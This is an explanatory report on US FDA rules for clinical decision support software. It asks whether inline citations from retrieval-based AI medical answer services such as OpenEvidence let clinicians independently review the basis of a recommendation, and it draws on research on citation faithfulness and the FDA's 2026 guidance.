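# Can citations from retrieval-based AI let clinicians independently review the basis of a recommendation?

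## The exemption for clinical decision support and how AI answers get their citations

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about patient care. Older forms include drug-interaction alerts, preventive care reminders and standard order sets. A newer form answers typed questions in prose. It searches the medical literature, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) writes a reply with inline citations, numbered markers that link a statement to a source. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some CDS software as medical devices. In 2016 Congress exempted some CDS software from this regulation. One condition of the exemption is that the maker intends the software to let a clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations. Nearly all services that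 give doctors cited answers operate without FDA review, and it is unsettled whether their citations meet this condition.

Suppose a doctor is treating a patient with type 2 diabetes whose estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood) has fallen to 40. The doctor asks an AI service whether the patient can stay on metformin, a common diabetes drug, and gets back a paragraph with five numbered references, all of which the doctor can open and read. Reading them may let the doctor review the state of the evidence on metformin in kidney disease, the reason the software answered as it did, or only the five documents. These can differ, and how much they differ depends on how the system produced the paragraph.

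### Device status and the 2016 exemption

If software counts as a device, its maker must meet the requirements described in the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*. The agency sorts devices into Classes I to III and regulates the higher classes more strictly. Most Class II devices need a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The maker cannot sell the device until the FDA agrees in writing. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, a more demanding process that includes clinical data. The maker must also register with the agency, list the product, and run a quality system, subject to FDA inspection, that covers design through servicing. After launch, it must report certain malfunctions and incidents in which the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious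 injury.

None of these requirements apply to software outside the device definition. Its maker does not have to show the FDA that the answers are accurate, and the device rules do not require the maker to report an answer that contributed to an injury.

The 21st Century Cures Act, which the president signed on December 13, 2016, moved the boundary. Section 3060 took five kinds of software function out of the device definition, among them billing systems and wellness apps. Two food-and-drug lawyers, Shapiro and Newberger (2017), in *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation*, treated the change as mostly a clarification. The terms for decision support make up section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j* has the codified text. In plain words, a software function falls outside the definition if:

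1. it does not take in or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart-monitor leads;
2. its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as published studies and practice guidelines;
3. its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
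4. its purpose is also to enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

A function must meet all four criteria, and the FDA calls software that does so Non-Device CDS in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A service that reads only text, searches journals and guidelines, and serves licensed clinicians can reasonably claim to meet the conditions on inputs, information and audience, although the FDA also limits how directive the advice may be. Much of the argument is then about the last criterion, independent review.

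Congress wrote the test to apply to each software function separately. An assistant that uses journal articles to answer questions and also interprets uploaded scans could have both an exempt function and a regulated one. When reviewing the regulated function, the FDA may consider how the exempt one affects it.

Whether software meets these conditions depends heavily on the meaning of "intended." *§ 801.4 Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), which the FDA wrote for its labeling rules, defines it as the objective intent of those legally responsible for the labeling. Regulators can infer that intent from a company's claims and advertising, the product's design, or the circumstances in which the company distributes it. So the exemption does not depend on whether a particular doctor opened the references. A line in the terms of service telling doctors to verify everything is evidence of intent,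 but it does not settle the matter, because a screen that makes the sources hard to reach is also evidence.

Congress also let the Secretary of Health and Human Services return a decision support function to device status after finding that its use "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The Secretary must publish the finding and its evidence with a proposed order, allow at least 30 days for comment, and then issue a final order. One factor in the finding is whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendation. This factor concerns the conditions of use, while the exemption itself concerns the maker's purpose, so a product could do well on one and badly on the other. No such order is needed to regulate software that meets the statutory criteria for Class III.

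The exemption is different from enforcement discretion, which is the FDA's decision not to enforce device requirements against a product that may legally be a device. Enforcement discretion does not make the product exempt.

### How a retrieval system builds an answer

Most cited-answer services use some form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds passages and a language model writes an answer with those passages in its input. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard medical version. Before anyone asks a question, engineers choose a collection of documents, such as journal papers, guidelines and textbooks, and split them into short passages. They then convert each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, using a model that gives similar vectors to passages with similar meanings.

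The system may rewrite the doctor's question before searching. "OK to keep metformin, eGFR 40?" might become a query about metformin in moderate chronic kidney disease. Kim and colleagues tested a system that searched with the model's own first response instead. Together with a filter that removed irrelevant passages, this raised accuracy on the harder medical question sets. It also let the model's first response influence which evidence was found, so evidence that agrees with the answer may be weaker confirmation than it appears.

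A search by meaning compares the query's vector with each passage's vector, typically by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A keyword search looks for shared terms instead. The difference can matter a lot in medicine. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a sentence about chlorotoxin for which a search by meaning returned a document about calitoxin. Both are toxins, but the document was useless as a citation. The paper's best results came from using a keyword search to find a long list of candidates, then ranking them by meaning.

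Many systems rank passages in a separate step, in which a slower model reads the query and each candidate passage together and rescores the passages. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that search by meaning, with query rewriting and this kind of reranking, worked best on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The system then keeps the top few passages (Kim and colleagues kept 16) and places them alongside the question in the prompt, the text given to the model that writes the answer. Because that model works from excerpts, a citation marker that links to a twelve-page trial report may refer to a single paragraph of it.

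The model then writes the answer piece by piece. Each piece depends on the question, the passages, and what the model learned in training, which for a large model includes a lot of medicine. Nothing in this process restricts the model to the passages. It may not follow an instruction to use only the supplied text, because that instruction is just more text in the prompt. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B both listed some references that were not among the 16 passages, and the annotators could find no publication matching some of those references.

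A model can also attach a valid-looking citation to a statement that came from its training. When GPT-4o cited retrieved passages that experts had judged irrelevant, about 95% of its statements were still correct, which suggests that much of their content came from training. This inference is weak because a passage judged irrelevant may still have supported the sentence that cited it. The experts judged each passage only by whether it supported the essential points of a reference answer.

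*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of adding citation markers to AI answers. In generation-time citation, the model writes text and markers in one pass, choosing each source based on the retrieved passages and what it has written so far. In post-hoc citation, the system drafts the answer first, then adds or checks sources. On FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, generation-time methods scored 94% on citation correctness but supplied only 27% of the sources they should have. Post-hoc methods scored 75% on correctness and supplied 74% of the sources. Saxena and colleagues recommend starting with post-hoc citation in high-stakes work such as medicine, largely because of this wider coverage.

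Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that citations added after an answer is generated are unfaithful by design, because they cannot reflect how the model arrived at the answer, and that citations written during generation might reflect this but are not guaranteed to. This doesn't really contradict Saxena and colleagues, who want the reader to find evidence for each claim, while Wallat and colleagues want to know whether that evidence produced the claim. A designer who optimizes for one of these goals may sacrifice the other.

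*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on methods that draw on outside evidence, reports that 58% of them search before writing and 18% search only after the answer exists. Some systems do both. Wang and colleagues' system, for example, cites sources while it writes, searches again for each finished statement, and merges the two sets of sources. A doctor reading its output would not be able to tell from the citation markers which sources came from which step.

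### What a citation can and cannot establish

An answer to the metformin question might state that "Metformin is contraindicated at an eGFR below 45" and cite the drug's FDA-approved label. The citation passes on existence because the label is real and the link goes to the right place. It fails on support, which requires the source to state what the answer claims it does, because the label puts the cutoff at 30. A doctor who opened the label would catch the mistake, but one who trusted the citation would stop the drug in a patient for whom the label permits continued use after an assessment of benefit and risk.

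If the sentence gave the number as 30 with the same marker, the cited source would exist and support the statement. But the model may have produced that figure from its training data, where it must have appeared many times, and attached the citation only because the source matched. The citation would then fail on faithfulness, because the model did not rely on the source to produce the statement. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Their formal definition counts a citation as faithful when the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A reader cannot check the causal effect, because faithful and post-rationalized sentences look identical on the screen. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe the marker as "a promise about provenance". The marker can misstate where a statement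 came from even when the statement is entirely true.

When a cited paper supports a model's statement, that is weak evidence that the model used the paper, as an experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. They had a small open model, Llama-3-8B, answer yes-or-no biomedical questions with explanations, once with no retrieved text and once with passages from PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical literature. In both conditions, a search tool then attached the three closest papers to each statement, so without retrieval the model had been given none of the papers it appeared to cite. Its answers were less accurate without retrieval (71% against 83%), but the attached papers fully supported a larger share of its statements (59% against 49%).

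How much this matters to a clinician is debatable. If a statement is true and a sound source supports it, the doctor has grounds to act on it, wherever it came from. Human experts also often recall a fact before looking up the reference. But Wallat and colleagues point out that medical documents are complex and support is hard to judge, so readers end up trusting that the model used the sources it cites. Clinicians also can't tell from a post-rationalized reference why the software favored one recommendation over another.

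The legal question contains the same ambiguity because section 520(o) does not define "basis". The word could mean the evidence that justifies a recommendation or the information the software used to reach it. A citation that supports the recommendation well can provide much of the justifying evidence, even if the system attached it afterwards, but it may not identify what the software used. In its guidance, the FDA asks for details of both.

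No single citation can show whether an answer is complete. Suppose the service tells the doctor that the patient can stay on metformin because the contraindication begins at an eGFR below 30, and cites the label, which the model did use. The same label advises prescribers to reassess the drug once eGFR drops below 45, but the answer leaves that out. The doctor could still find this caution by opening the source. But if the missing caution is in a guideline or trial that the search never returned, the doctor could check every reference without learning that it exists. Kim and colleagues could score a related kind of completeness, the coverage of essential points, only because they had a list from outside the system of 1,925 points drawn from reference answers to their 200 questions, which a doctor in a clinic doesn't have.

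## The FDA's January 2026 guidance on independent review

Because Congress did not define "basis," makers of decision support software look to the FDA's reading of the independent-review criterion, which the agency calls Criterion 4. The current reading is in the guidance the FDA issued on January 6, 2026 and reissued on January 29 with a small correction. The FDA states at the start that the guidance is not binding. The word "should" marks a suggestion, and a maker can take another approach if clinicians can still review the basis of the recommendations independently. So a product that skips some of the recommended items may still be exempt. But the guidance's examples of software that passes and software that fails are good evidence of how the agency would treat a real product.

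### What the FDA recommends

The maker should state what the software is for, which clinicians should use it and which patients it covers. It should also list the medical information the software needs and explain in plain language how to obtain it, why it matters and how good it must be.

It should also describe how the developers built and validated the algorithm. This includes the general approach (the FDA's examples are meta-analysis, expert panels, statistical modeling and "AI/ML techniques") and the results of any clinical studies that validated the recommendations. It should describe the underlying data in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the patients resemble their own and whether the developers tested the algorithm on separate data.

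The maker can put all of this in the labeling, the written material that accompanies a product, and so has to write it only once. The FDA's remaining item belongs in the output itself, where each recommendation should come with the relevant patient facts and a note of what is unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value.

In the passage most relevant to citations, the FDA says that a software maker should explain the underlying sources in plain language, however complex or proprietary the software is. The intended user should be able to identify, obtain and understand these sources. Acceptable sources include practice guidelines with a date or version, published literature, and information the developer has given the user. The inputs behind a recommendation should not omit material information. The FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the logic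 applied to the patient, for example how the patient's data matched the criteria in a guideline.

In 2026 the FDA added a warning about information overload, advising makers to put the details that matter most to the decision first and make the rest available as appropriate. It also notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion. At a public briefing in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Aneesh Deoras of the agency's digital health center said it had no specific recommendations for this testing, but may request usability information if it questions whether a product meets the criterion. A vendor that has never watched doctors use its references has therefore broken no rule, but it would have little usability information to give the agency if asked.

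### An apixaban dose for one patient

A doctor might ask an AI service what dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents clots, to prescribe for a 78-year-old patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The doctor tells the service that the patient weighs 58 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL, a blood level that rises as the kidneys work less well.

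The current label, in the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for the brand Eliquis, sets the usual dose for nonvalvular atrial fibrillation at 5 mg twice daily. The dose drops to 2.5 mg twice daily if the patient meets at least two of three conditions:

- age of 80 or over
- weight of 60 kg or less
- creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more

This patient is too young to meet the age condition but meets the other two, so the label recommends 2.5 mg.

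Suppose the service answers that the dose tested for preventing stroke in atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice daily, and cites the abstract of *Apixaban for Reduction in Stroke and Other Thromboembolic Events in Atrial Fibrillation* (2011), which reports the ARISTOTLE trial. The trial is real, and the abstract says it compared apixaban, 5 mg twice daily, with the older drug warfarin in 18,201 patients. So the citation passes on existence and support, and also on faithfulness if the model took the sentence from the abstract. But the answer points the doctor to twice the dose that the label recommends for this patient.

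Opening the link would not reveal the error, because the abstract mentions only the 5 mg dose. The full trial report also mentions the lower dose, which the investigators gave to patients who met two of the same three conditions.

A citation to the label would help the doctor much more. The FDA accepts functions that make recommendations on a prescription drug consistent with its current label, provided they also meet Criterion 4. In a footnote, the agency advises makers of such software to display the source prominently and give users a way to get up-to-date information. For drug interaction alerts, it suggests a direct link to a trusted source such as DailyMed, the government's online collection of drug labels, and an inline citation can provide that link.

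The table compares the two citations against the FDA's recommendations.

| Recommended item | Citation to the trial abstract | Citation to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients of the software | Empty | Empty |
| Inputs the software needs | Empty | Partly filled: names age, weight and creatinine, but not what the software used |
| General method | Empty | Empty |
| Data relied on | Partly filled: outlines the trial | Partly filled: gives the dosing rule |
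| Validation of the software | Empty | Empty |
| How the logic applied to this patient | Empty | Empty: the doctor must apply the rule |
| What is unknown about this patient | Empty | Partly filled: lists cautions, but not which facts are missing |
| Source identified and available | Filled for the abstract only | Filled |

The doctor would need a study of this service's own answers to know how often it gets doses right. A long list of references can easily look like validation, but drug trials like ARISTOTLE, which tested apixaban, don't measure the service's accuracy, however many it cites.

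The rows on the patient are the easiest to fill, because the service can do it in the text of the answer. It could write that 58 kg and 1.6 mg/dL meet two of the three conditions and that an age of 78 does not meet the third. A careful answer would also list as unknown the patient's other medicines and whether the patient has a prosthetic heart valve, because the question mentioned neither. According to the label, patients on 2.5 mg should avoid certain drugs that raise apixaban levels, such as ketoconazole and ritonavir, and apixaban is not recommended for patients with prosthetic heart valves. Two sentences of this kind and one link to the dosing section would follow the FDA's advice on overload better than a paragraph with ten references.

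### The tools that pass and the tools that fail

One of the examples that pass is a tool that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease by applying practice guidelines to the patient's record. The clinician can see which guidelines the tool applies, and the guidelines give enough information about how they were developed and the studies behind them. The output explains how the patient's data match the criteria for each option and reports whether any expected information was missing from the record. The maker also explains in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. The FDA lists this explanation in addition to the guidelines, which suggests that a maker must explain its software even when it names a good source.

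A chemotherapy tool also passes. It ranks approved drugs for a patient's cancer by analyzing outcomes in a database of clinical studies. The clinician can see how the developers selected the studies, which full reports the tool relies on, and how strong each study is, including its size and whether it was randomized. The tool shows the basis of the ranking and the studies that most closely match the patient, along with warnings and contraindications from the drug labels.

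The depression tool does almost the same job. It ranks authorized treatments using outcomes from a database of clinical studies, and it shows the clinician which facts it took from the record. The FDA still classifies it as a device because it does not give the user the full study reports, and does not identify the studies that best match the patient or other considerations such as the warnings on the label. The two tools could run the same analysis and still differ in legal status because of what the clinician can see.

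The other failing example is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and summarize its performance. But the clinician cannot tell what the tool took from the patient's record or the radiologist's report, or which variables most influenced the suggestions. The developers also omit details such as whether the development and validation data were independent and how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity. Without these, the FDA reasons, clinicians cannot judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

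In both failing examples, the FDA assumes that the decision is not urgent and that the clinician has the time and training to assess the studies. A vendor therefore cannot rely only on its users' expertise in reading papers.

None of the guidance's examples is a service that answers whatever a doctor types, so a vendor has to argue by analogy. An answer that quotes a current guideline and shows how the patient fits it resembles the kidney tool. An answer that lists references without showing which ones studied similar patients is closer to the depression tool. The same service may produce both kinds of answer. Because the legal test is what the maker intends a function to do, a single poor answer would not turn the service into a device, but a design that regularly failed to show how the sources apply to the patient would be evidence against the maker.

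### Abstracts, paywalls and a model's training

The objection about full reports in the depression example poses a problem for services that cite the medical literature. Many of their links lead to PubMed, which holds abstracts and links to papers but not the papers themselves, or to a publisher's page that requires payment. On a strict reading, a doctor who can open only a trial's abstract does not have the full report that the FDA expects.

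The example could be read less strictly. The FDA gave two reasons together for failing the depression tool, so it is unclear whether missing reports would be enough on their own. In the chemotherapy example, the agency wrote that the maker identifies the full reports, which is a little weaker than making them available. In the general text, the FDA asks for sources that are available to the intended user. A physician at a university hospital may have access to almost any journal through the library, while one in a small rural practice may have access to very few. A vendor that sells to both would have a stronger case if it licensed the full text for all its users.

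The FDA recommends inputs that do not omit material information, and the ARISTOTLE abstract omits the dose reduction that the patient in the apixaban case needs. This is a problem for a reply that a vendor might also make, that its software searched only abstracts and so the abstracts are the studies' "full report" for that software. If the software never had the full paper, the omission affects the recommendation itself as well as the doctor's ability to check it.

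Material from a model's training is harder to fit into the guidance. If a model states the apixaban rule from its training, there may be no identifiable document for the doctor to obtain. The service can search for a matching source afterwards, which works well for a rule printed on a drug label. The doctor then has an accepted source that justifies the dose, although the software did not use it. Whether this is enough depends on whether "basis" means the supporting evidence or what the software used, and the guidance addresses both.

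The FDA is stricter about statements that no source matches. It says it would regulate software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a diagnostic recommendation if the software uses information that no one can verify as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources." At the March briefing, Deoras explained that such software fails Criterion 2, which concerns medical information. An uncited claim from a model's training could therefore put software at risk of failing two criteria.

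The mammography example also suggests that a general description of the training data would not help much. The maker of the failing mammography tool at least gave the number of cases and sites, which is more than a vendor tells doctors by saying only that its model learned from "the medical literature." The comparison is imperfect because a cited-answer service can usually show a published source for its suggestions, while the mammography tool could not. It applies best to the parts of an answer that have no citation.

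### Urgent decisions

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive tasks to meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, a problem that good citations cannot solve. The agency also expects automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, to increase when a user has no time to consider other information.

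A clinician choosing an apixaban dose at a routine appointment has time to check the drug label. If the same patient arrives at an emergency department bleeding into the brain, clinicians have only minutes to decide how to reverse the drug. In the FDA's example of an urgent drug decision, software that assesses the likelihood of poisoning by digoxin, a heart drug, and indicates an antidote for high-risk patients is a device. A general question-answering service accepts both routine and urgent questions in the same text box. Its maker could say that it does not intend the service for emergencies, but advertising aimed at emergency physicians would undercut that statement.

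Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the FDA left open which decisions count as time-critical. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours fails under the guidance. But Deoras said in March that not every recommendation about harm within 24 hours necessarily fails, and that an acute care setting does not by itself make software a device. He said it depends on whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis for the recommendation. That principle is sensible, but it doesn't give developers a specific time threshold to design around.

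### From the 2017 draft to the 2026 revision

The FDA has changed its position several times on what independent review requires. Under its first draft guidance, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), the clinician should be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software, and the supporting sources should be publicly available. A dose taken from the apixaban label would easily have met this standard, since anyone can look up the label and apply the rule, but an answer that depended on a paywalled trial might not have.

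Industry groups and makers of electronic health records objected to the demand for public sources. In *Industry Raises Concerns With FDA Draft Guidance*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the records company athenahealth argues that the critical question is whether the user can get the information, even if the public cannot.

The FDA moved in that direction in its September 2019 draft. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019) reports that the agency dropped both the public-source rule and the requirement that clinicians be able to reach the same recommendation. It asked instead for a description of the data and a plain-language account of the logic. The draft also allowed machine learning software to qualify if its maker explained the logic and inputs. However, Lenz (2019), in *FDA Issues a Second Draft Guidance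 for Clinical Decision Support Software*, still read the draft's central test as whether a clinician could independently confirm the output from the same inputs and basis.

In the 2019 draft, the FDA also sorted software by risk, using categories from an international forum of device regulators. The categories depended on how serious the patient's condition was and whether the software merely informed a decision or drove it. Lenz explains that the FDA planned not to enforce device requirements for software that informed clinicians about non-serious conditions, even if they could not review the basis of its recommendations. Atrial fibrillation, which can lead to a disabling stroke, would hardly have counted as non-serious, so an apixaban tool would still have needed a reviewable basis.

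The FDA abandoned this scheme in its final guidance of September 2022. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) lists the conditions that replaced it under Criterion 3, which covers supporting or providing recommendations, including that software could not give a specific treatment output or directive or support time-critical decisions. The FDA cited automation bias, reasoning that a user who gets a single answer is more likely to accept it than one who gets a list of options. *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, by another law firm, Akin Gump, describes the resulting exemption as significantly narrower than the one in the 2019 draft.

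The rule against single answers suited some medical questions poorly. The label recommends one apixaban dose for the 78-year-old patient, and a tool that offered both 2.5 mg and 5 mg to avoid giving a single answer would be less useful and possibly less safe. Covington describes a general problem in which developers seemed to need a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate. It was unclear how the FDA would have treated a single dose taken from a drug's label, because its list of acceptable functions already included recommendations that agree with the label.

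The 2026 guidance keeps the FDA's legal interpretation that software giving a specific output fails Criterion 3. But the FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) observe in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency can withdraw this discretion later. Covington adds that the FDA does not explain how a developer should decide whether only one option is appropriate.

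This makes the independent-review criterion more important for services that give direct answers. A service that tells the doctor "2.5 mg twice daily" may need enforcement discretion because it gives a single answer, and it gets that discretion only if its citations let the doctor review the basis for the answer.

The agency also moved its rule on urgent decisions from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. Critics had complained that the statute does not mention time. The rule still rests on interpretation, but it is easier to defend under Criterion 4, because a clinician who has no time to review the basis of a recommendation arguably cannot review it. Some of the old wording remained in the January 6 text, and the law firm Polsinelli noticed it two days later in National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The January 29 correction removed that wording from the discussion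 of Criterion 3.

### Reactions to the revision

Gonzalez and Newberger write that the disclosures in the 2022 guidance seemed "virtually impossible to meet," partly because developers did not know how to explain an output without revealing proprietary information. They welcome the 2026 version, which keeps most of those disclosures but asks for a summary of the general approach at a level of detail suited to the user. Polsinelli similarly interprets the change to mean that describing the software's logic or methods is now one way to help meet the criterion, and that other descriptions may also be enough.

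The looser wording suits language models. A vendor can explain which journals its service searches, how it ranks the passages and what instructions it gives the model, but would find it much harder to explain why the model wrote a particular sentence. A vendor can therefore provide the summary that the FDA now asks for, although the FDA still recommends showing how the logic applied to the patient.

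According to Polsinelli, other critics, including former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb, feared that the 2022 guidance would lead developers to limit useful AI products to avoid the cost and uncertainty of device regulation. Martin Makary, the commissioner in January 2026, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. The agency issued it without first asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size.

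Goodman and Morgan (2026), by contrast, warn in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that the FDA may have loosened its policy too much. The two University of Maryland researchers expect many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses to reach clinics without FDA vetting, including tools that would probably have needed it under the earlier policy. They also doubt that explainable and traceable outputs are enough. They argue that researchers still need to find out how much information to give doctors, when and in what form, since too little could let a patient's problem go unnoticed and too much could bury the important details. The FDA also warns about overload but does not specify how much information is too much. Even Gonzalez and Newberger, who welcome much of the revision, ask whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety, and single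 out risk scores and likely diagnoses that no one has properly validated.

The FDA's guidance makes a substantial change for software that gives a single answer, since a maker that meets the other criteria no longer has to expect enforcement. The change to the independent review criterion is modest. Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, and Danielle Faruq, a digital health specialist at the agency, said at the March briefing that the recommendations on this criterion had not fundamentally changed. A cited-answer service that failed the criterion in 2022 because its users could not see the basis of its advice would probably still fail it in 2026.

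Lawyers on several sides noticed that the guidance barely mentions AI, despite the way the FDA announced it. The only mention is the phrase "AI/ML techniques" in the list of general approaches. Covington calls the guidance silent on AI and notes that it does not address how chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria. Asked about large language models at the March briefing, Deoras answered that such software "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables a clinician to review the basis independently, and referred developers back to the guidance. A company that wants a firmer answer about its own product can submit a formal request for a device determination.

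## OpenEvidence, the cited-answer service most US doctors use

OpenEvidence has to judge its own legal position because the FDA has not explained how chatbots for clinicians could meet Criterion 4. Its service answers medical questions with cited prose. It had 915,000 verified US clinician users in July 2026, including more than 690,000 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. OpenEvidence (2026) said in a press release that month that most US physicians use the service every day.

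### What a doctor sees and who pays for it

A doctor types a question on the website or in a phone app and gets a summary with inline references that link to the literature. *OpenEvidence*, a review in a medical library journal, lists drug doses, side effects, interactions, treatment options and guideline updates among the subjects the service handles. Users can also get an email when there is news on a question they have asked.

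OpenEvidence promises on its app listing that every answer is "always sourced, cited, and grounded in the peer-reviewed medical literature." It advertises content from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which publishes cancer guidelines. It also partners with Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews.

These agreements may ease the problem of abstracts and paywalls, but a license that lets the software use an article may not let the doctor open it. In its terms of use, the company disclaims responsibility for the availability of linked sites. Michelle Kraft, a librarian quoted in UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*, complains that she cannot assess the service's sources or help clinicians reach the full text because librarians lack the provider number needed to log in.

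That number is the National Provider Identifier (NPI), which the US government issues to health care professionals. The app listing restricts the service to verified professionals, but another product review, also titled *OpenEvidence*, found the web version open to anyone. Who can use the service matters legally because the exemption covers only recommendations to health care professionals. Checking NPIs is good evidence that the company intends the service for them, though the open website is evidence against this.

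The service is free to clinicians, and advertising pays for it. OpenEvidence (2024) describes an "impenetrable separation" between advertisements and answers, and says the two come from unconnected systems. A doctor can't confirm this by opening the references, because they don't show which papers the software left out.

The company now also has agreements with two New York hospital systems, NewYork-Presbyterian and Mount Sinai, and Sutter Health and Cedars-Sinai are building the service into their electronic records. Daniel Nadler, the founder and chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company is developing a version without advertising for large health systems. Access to patient records could help the software follow the FDA's recommendation to show how a source applies to a particular patient.

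### The company's regulatory position

OpenEvidence operates without FDA review and appears never to have argued publicly that its citations satisfy Criterion 4. Outsiders have to infer its position from its terms and its marketing, which are hard to reconcile.

OpenEvidence's *Network Terms of Use* (2025) offers the company's information "for educational and informational purposes only." The company says it does not intend the service to diagnose, recommend a particular product or therapy, or replace a professional's judgment. The terms make the user solely responsible for evaluating the information and cap the company's total liability at $100. They do not mention the FDA, device status or independent review. In 2025, a notice at the foot of the company's advertising page called the service "an experimental technology demonstrator."

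These disclaimers seem to address whether the service would be a device even without the exemption, a question that comes before Criterion 4. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) explains that software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A company that intends its software only to educate could argue that it falls outside that definition. But that argument fits poorly with the exemption for decision support, which covers software intended to support or provide recommendations. OpenEvidence could argue in the alternative that its service isn't a device or that it qualifies for the exemption, but each argument would weaken the other.

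The marketing sounds much more like decision support. The app's subtitle is "Clinical Decision Support." In the July 2026 press release, the company says professionals trust it "to make high-stakes clinical decisions at the point of care," and mentions life-or-death treatment decisions when explaining why evidence quality matters. The FDA can infer intended use from advertising, so it may give these claims more weight than the disclaimers.

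OpenEvidence's terms also say not to use the content in a life-threatening or emergency situation. But the surrounding text tells readers to call their own health care provider or 911, so this reads as a warning to patients. It is weak evidence that the company doesn't intend emergency physicians to use the service.

The terms provide little of the information that the FDA recommends disclosing. They identify the intended users, limit the content to drugs legally available in the United States, and warn that it does not cover every precaution or interaction. They don't describe how the software selects evidence or how well its answers have performed in tests. A Quinnipiac University library guide comparing OpenEvidence with an expert-written reference notes that experts do not review OpenEvidence's answers and that outsiders don't know exactly what is in its training data or when the company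 adds to it. The company could publish these details elsewhere. But if it relies on citations alone to meet Criterion 4, they must give clinicians most of what they need to independently review the basis of a recommendation.

### The argument from medical training

The company's executives have defended the service in terms close to the statute's. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that Travis Zack, the chief medical officer, sees doctors using it to find vetted literature that can inform their decisions without dictating them. Nadler argues that doctors' training lets them judge how accurate such systems are. The company says that new users typically start with questions they already know the answers to, decide from the replies how much to trust the service, and then move on to other questions.

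Trying familiar questions is a reasonable way to get to know any reference work, and Congress also assumed a trained reader when it limited the exemption to software for professionals. But this test shows only roughly how often the service is right. If a doctor tries 20 familiar questions and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The test questions also come from what the doctor already knows, while many later ones may not. *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026), on the family physician's blog Common Sense Family Doctor, reports a *JAMA* study of the service's queries in which 70% of those from surgeons were on nonsurgical topics.

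Knowing that a source is usually reliable is different from reviewing the basis for its advice. A doctor who trusts a colleague for being right 19 times out of 20 is still relying on that colleague. Zack's account of doctors reading the literature fits Criterion 4 much better than Nadler's account of them learning to trust the answers.

### EvidenceGrade

As OpenEvidence itself acknowledges, Zack's argument has a gap because a peer-reviewed paper can still be weak evidence. An AI summary may give a small observational study the same prominence as a large randomized trial. In July 2026 OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which gives an answer a letter grade for the strength of the evidence behind it.

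Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that the system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores every retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance. He said a trained model assigns the letter grade based on the strength of the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are, and how directly they apply to the question.

| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
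| A | The best achievable designs for the question, such as randomized trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-conducted prospective cohorts, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest samples or surrogate outcomes (a laboratory measure, for example, in place of a patient's health) |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or stronger designs with serious limitations |
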